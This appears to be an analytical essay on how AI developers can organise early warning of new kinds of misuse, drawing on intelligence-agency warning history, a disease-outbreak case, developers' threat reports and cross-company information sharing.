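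If only one reviewer sees a threat, the case should get a second look but not be referred to the police. Suppose 12 reviewers each independently see a threat in 5 per cent of harmless cases. At least one of them will see a threat in 46 per cent of harmless cases, so letting any one reviewer trigger a referral would send nearly half of these cases to the police. Three or more will see a threat in only about 2 per cent. Agreement among several reviewers is therefore much stronger evidence than one reviewer's judgement, provided they did not influence each other.

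The deadlines matter because a delay can keep a warning from leading to action as easily as a refusal can. Israel's army had a procedure for dissent, but an officer could still put off discussing the sergeant's warning about Hamas. Requiring the executive to give a written reason makes it harder to let a case lapse, and gives any later inquiry a more reliable record than people's memories.

Staff also have to believe that using the route will not damage their careers. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, a reviewer who has read about the dispute may hesitate to challenge a manager. A company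 can get some idea of whether staff trust the route by counting how often they use it. If hundreds of difficult cases pass in a year without an objection, it is more likely that reviewers are keeping quiet than that they agree about everything.

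## Who should do the warning work?

Someone has to notice a possible new kind of misuse before a procedure for handling disagreement about it can help. An AI developer could leave this to a warning desk, a few people whose only job is to look for new kinds of misuse, or it could expect every investigator to watch for them while working on ordinary cases. American intelligence agencies have tried both arrangements, and neither has a clearly better record.

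### The American warning post

The United States created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1979. The officer advised the director of central intelligence, coordinated warning across the agencies and, from 1982, reported directly to the director. According to Hanauer and Connell, the post was weaker than its formal role suggests. The task force that reviewed American warning in 1992, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, found that the officer had never had enough support or operational responsibility. The task force wanted ordinary analysts trained in warning, a warning staff in each agency, and one official who was clearly accountable. The last change did not fully happen until 2006.

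Charles Allen, who held the warning post in 1990, judged in late July that Iraq would probably attack Kuwait, but he did not persuade most senior officials. The warning failure over Kuwait was therefore not simply a failure of the warning post.

In 2011 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the post because, he said, "every officer is a warning officer". (Hanauer and Connell also give the year as 2010.) Davis had already described this idea as official doctrine in January 2003, and thought it was probably true "if intent rather than effect is the standard".

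Robert Hutchings and Gregory Treverton, two former heads of the National Intelligence Council, think it is unrealistic to expect warning work from analysts who spend their days answering policymakers' immediate questions. They point out that when a task is everyone's job, nobody is accountable for it. Hanauer and Connell add that analysts receive little or no training in warning. This is a serious criticism of Clapper's decision, because an agency that relies on all its analysts for warning needs to train all of them.

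In 2013, responsibility for warning passed to managers who already oversaw collection, analysis, counterintelligence and budgets. When Hanauer and Connell wrote in 2024, there was again a senior adviser for warning, with few staff. The Defense Department had its own warning network, which did not include the CIA.

It is hard to tell whether abolishing the post did any harm. While it existed, the agencies failed to warn of India's nuclear test in 1998 and did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. After it was gone, they correctly warned that Russia could invade Ukraine. But an army massing on a border is much easier to see than preparations for a secret test or a plot by a few dozen people, so comparing these cases is a poor way to judge whether the post was useful.

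### The case for specialists

*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) examines whether warning needs specialists. Although Proctor was once a senior analyst in the Defense Department's warning network, he finds no convincing argument that warning requires special talents. Cynthia Grabo's list of what makes a good warning analyst includes initiative, hard work and a willingness to risk being wrong, which an employer would want in any analyst.

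Proctor thinks warning requires a different habit of mind from most analysis. Most analysts try to find the most likely explanation, while warning requires them to keep asking what else is possible. It is hard for one person to do both, because people find it harder to challenge an explanation once they have settled on it. An investigator who has spent a week establishing that 20 accounts belong to a debt collector is not the best person to ask whether they belong to a fraudster. Proctor believes training can teach the habit that warning requires, so he does not rule out that every analyst could do warning work.

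He is much more doubtful that every office could. Offices face constant demand for reports on current events. Promotion may depend on how much an analyst publishes, and an office needs a settled position it can defend. All of this discourages people from spending a month on something that will probably come to nothing.

Davis's account of the CIA fits this. He estimates that the agency divided its analysts roughly equally between immediate and longer-term threats until the end of the 1980s. Staff cuts in the 1990s seemed to fall more heavily on the longer-term work, and after September 11 the agency's leaders moved many more analysts to immediate threats. This is an insider's estimate, and he admits that his definitions are generous. Still, it suggests that longer-term work loses analysts both when budgets shrink and when a disaster makes people take threats seriously.

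### The case against a separate desk

A warning desk may lack expertise, access and influence. At an AI developer, for example, its staff would know less about payment fraud than the fraud investigators do. They might not see the investigators' case notes, and they would still have to persuade managers to act.

John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who taught warning to American intelligence officers, are among the strongest critics of leaving the job to everyone. In *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, a review of their 2019 book, Manosevitz says they want a small unit of senior analysts that can send out warnings without first agreeing the text with other offices. Manosevitz, an intelligence officer himself, objects that they ignore the risks of groupthink, confirmation bias and picking only convenient evidence. Bypassing other offices would get an unusual idea to senior officials before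 anyone could water it down, but it would also exclude the people most likely to know why the idea was wrong.

According to another review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, the same book also supports a hybrid in which a few specialists work with the ordinary analysts instead of replacing them. Proctor sees the appeal but expects disputes over who is responsible for what. He also doubts that such a unit would get the authority to assign work, the access to leaders and the willing audience it would need.

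Israel's experience supports these doubts. Its separate devil's advocate unit was right about Hamas's intentions but was tiny and changed nothing.

A separate unit whose job is to tell leaders unwelcome things is also an easy target for those leaders. The US intelligence agencies' Strategic Futures Group did long-range forecasting and published a report on global trends every four years. In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, accused the group of neglecting its purpose and using its work to push a partisan agenda. ODNI complained that a draft of the next report ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The accusation is weak evidence about the quality of the group's work, since it came from leaders whose priorities the draft contradicted.

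Proctor's own, more modest suggestion is that an organisation does not need a warning office but should decide explicitly who looks for new threats, who tracks known ones, who follows a crisis hour by hour and who makes sure that decision-makers get the warnings. A few specialists could coordinate this work and occasionally assign tasks to others. He based these ideas on published documents, a workshop and discussions with 11 intelligence professionals, but did not measure whether organisations that work this way give better warnings.

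### Dead birds in New York

Disease surveillance faces a similar choice, because the first sign of an outbreak usually reaches a busy doctor rather than an outbreak specialist. In August 1999, a hospital doctor in Queens, New York, told the city's health department about two patients with unexplained brain inflammation. Investigators found more cases, and in early September officials announced that the cause was St Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease.

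Crows had been dying around the city too. Tracey McNamara, a pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, found that some of the zoo's birds were dying. This did not fit the diagnosis, because St Louis encephalitis does not normally kill birds. Laboratories did not establish until late September that the people and the birds had West Nile virus, which nobody had previously found in the Western Hemisphere.

The doctor's report supports making warning everyone's job, but it was useful because an office had staff with the time and duty to follow it up. The dead birds are a reason to have someone look across professional boundaries, since one profession was seeing the sick people and another was seeing the birds. This is a single famous case, and doctors presumably also report many odd illnesses that turn out to be nothing, but it suggests that the two arrangements work best together.

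### Pieces held by different teams

A developer could easily divide a pattern between teams in the same way. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models' abilities. One threat intelligence team handled all of them. Other developers might give each area its own team, which would let staff build expertise but make some cases harder to recognise.

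In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group that the company classed under hacking also gained access to private camera feeds and stole military drone technology. If a separate team had handled each type of misuse, surveillance staff might have noticed the cameras while weapons staff noticed the drones, and each team could have thought its case was small.

A developer can miss a threat if its teams don't combine their observations. Suppose three teams each notice one odd thing about the same group of accounts, and each observation is six times as likely if the accounts belong to a new kind of fraud as if they don't. Before the observations, the chance of fraud is 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. One observation raises the odds to 6 to 99, or about 6 per cent. If the company investigates only when the chance is above 10 per cent, none of the teams will investigate. If the observations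 are independent, combining them multiplies the odds by six three times, to 216 to 99, or about 69 per cent. Observations from teams that look at different things are more likely to be independent than two flags for the same activity, but someone should still check.

### When current cases take all the time

Even a team with no internal divisions may never get round to searching for new misuse. Suppose ten investigators can each close two cases a week, and 18 cases usually arrive. That leaves room for two more cases, or one person's week, which the team plans to spend searching. Then 25 cases arrive in one week. Nobody searches that week, and clearing the backlog of five takes up the spare time for another two and a half weeks. Over those three and a half weeks, a fraud that doubles every fortnight grows from 20 accounts to about 67.

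Protected time would prevent this by reserving one investigator for the search even in busy weeks. But the other nine can close only 18 cases a week, so after the busy week they would have a backlog of seven cases that never shrank. Managers would have to let some cases wait, close some with less work or hire someone. Protected time works only if they choose among these options in advance, because a case with a known victim will always seem more urgent than a search that may find nothing.

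The table compares this with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it is meant to fix | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Current cases crowd out the search | Davis's account supports the diagnosis but does not test the remedy | Managers may take the time back in a busy month |
| Rotating staff | A permanent desk loses expertise, and investigators become attached to their explanations | Argument only | A slow pattern may outlast someone's turn |
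| Shared log of unexplained observations | Different people hold different pieces | Several past failures, but no test | It may fill with entries that nobody reads |
| Reporting line outside product teams | Managers with other priorities block a warning | Mixed | Access to leaders does not guarantee influence |

Rotating investigators through the warning desk would staff it with people who know the current cases, and they would return to investigations with a habit of asking what else is possible. Six months is probably long enough to learn the work, and if terms overlap by three months, someone on the desk will always have some experience. But nobody seems to have tested rotation in warning work, and a developer with only three investigators could not do it.

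The log has the best historical support. In 2001, an FBI agent's memo about flight schools did not reach the managers who needed it, and in 2022, Israeli officers evaluated Hamas's attack plan without knowing about the earlier version. In both cases, a searchable record might have helped the organization connect the information it already had, but only if someone had searched it.

For that reason, a log needs a reader as well as writers. An investigator who closes a case with something still unexplained could spend five minutes recording which accounts were involved, when they were opened, what was odd and what the ordinary explanation might be. The person on protected time would read the week's entries, search for earlier ones that match, and save the account records before the developer deletes them. After a year, the team could count how many entries had led to anything and use that to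 decide how much attention new ones deserve.

The evidence on direct reporting lines is mixed, because the American warning officer had direct access to the director and still lacked support. But a developer has a particular reason to try one. A product head who may have to approve a restriction that would annoy paying customers should not also decide whether anyone hears the argument for it. Davis would also have the officials who must act on warnings help choose topics and monitor trends. This might make them more willing to believe bad news, but it could also steer the search away from subjects they would rather avoid. A sensible compromise would let managers suggest topics but not veto them.

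For a team of about ten, the cheapest reasonable combination is one person with protected time for warning work, a rotation and a log. A much larger company could also afford a small permanent desk. Either could then plant test cases to find out whether its arrangement detects new misuse any sooner. No intelligence service has established whether its own arrangement leads to earlier warning.

### Misuse that spans several companies

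However a developer organises its staff, they can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", and the reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's help.

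The progress reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI's main evidence is the user's own description, but its investigators found online activity that matched some of it.

If the user had never returned to edit those reports, the refusal would have looked like a success in OpenAI's records. Another AI company might not have been able to correct that impression, because the operators also ran models on their own computers. The social media companies could see the fake accounts, so they were better placed to help.

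Spreading misuse across companies also delays recognition when each company can see its own part. Suppose a fraud group divides 20 accounts equally among four developers, and an investigator would notice 20 accounts but not five. If the number doubles every two weeks, each developer will have 20 accounts after four weeks, and the group will have 80 in total. If the developers had shared what they saw at the start, they could have recognised the group four weeks earlier.

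Other kinds of company hold different information about the same operation. OpenAI banned accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that wrote batches of comments for accounts on X and Telegram. The X and Telegram accounts appeared to be in different parts of the world, but OpenAI could see that their comments had a common source. X and Telegram could see who read the comments. In a romance scam run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day from victims. OpenAI could not verify this, but the banks and payment companies that handled the money might have been able to.

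### What companies can share

Account identifiers, such as email addresses and payment details, are the easiest information to use because the company that receives them can search its records in minutes. However, a careful fraudster will use different ones for each service, and identifiers are personal data. Companies can compare coded versions instead, which is meant to show each company only the identifiers they have in common. But someone can still work out a coded phone number by coding every possible number until one matches.

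Descriptions of methods stay useful for longer, because changing how a group works takes more effort than opening a new email account, but they also match more innocent people. A description can help without a formal agreement. OpenAI, for example, used a published Anthropic report to link an influence operation on Claude to one that OpenAI had disrupted. Descriptions are harder to share when companies give the same group different names. Anthropic calls the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, and its evidence is consistent with public reports about a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's account appeared.

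Early, unexplained signs would be the most useful for finding new misuse, but companies have the least reason to share them, because most will not lead to a finding and they fit no existing category. A developer could share one by asking, "Has anyone else seen groups of accounts that opened in the same week and send only payment reminders?" The question contains no personal data, and another company can answer it in an hour or two. Even a "no" would suggest that the pattern is confined to one service or that the others cannot see it.

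There is some evidence that sharing leads to detections. OpenAI's tip about Kenya, for example, led Anthropic to an account producing fake political posts. But both companies already knew about influence operations, so neither this case nor the one OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report shows that sharing can reveal a new kind of misuse. Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but outsiders can't tell from this how often it does so or what the recipients find.

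### Who should pass it on

Companies can exchange information directly, or through an industry body or a government. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An agreement like this allows staff to share information, but it doesn't ensure that they will report a pattern they cannot yet explain.

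American banks and other industries have long had centres for sharing information about security threats. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Automated hacking would be a natural thing to report to this centre, but payment fraud or a fake grassroots campaign might fall outside its remit, so it could miss them.

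Privacy law limits what companies can reveal about their users, and competition law makes them cautious about talking to rivals. Exchanging technical signs of fraud is very different from fixing prices, but jointly deciding which customers to refuse is closer to what competition authorities worry about, so each company should decide for itself what to do with a tip. When the misuse is new, concern for reputation may be a greater obstacle to sharing, since a developer that asks about a strange pattern is admitting that it has one and does not understand it.

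A neutral body could pass on the question without naming the company that asked. But anonymous reports are easy to count more than once. If one developer tells two others about a suspicion and all three report it, the body will have three reports of a single observation. Each report should therefore cite the original observation, even if the observer stays anonymous.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If four developers automatically ban everyone on a shared list, a debt collector whom one of them has misjudged will lose access to all four. A company that receives a tip should check its own records rather than treat the tip as proof. If the sender later clears the account, the correction needs to reach everyone who received the tip.
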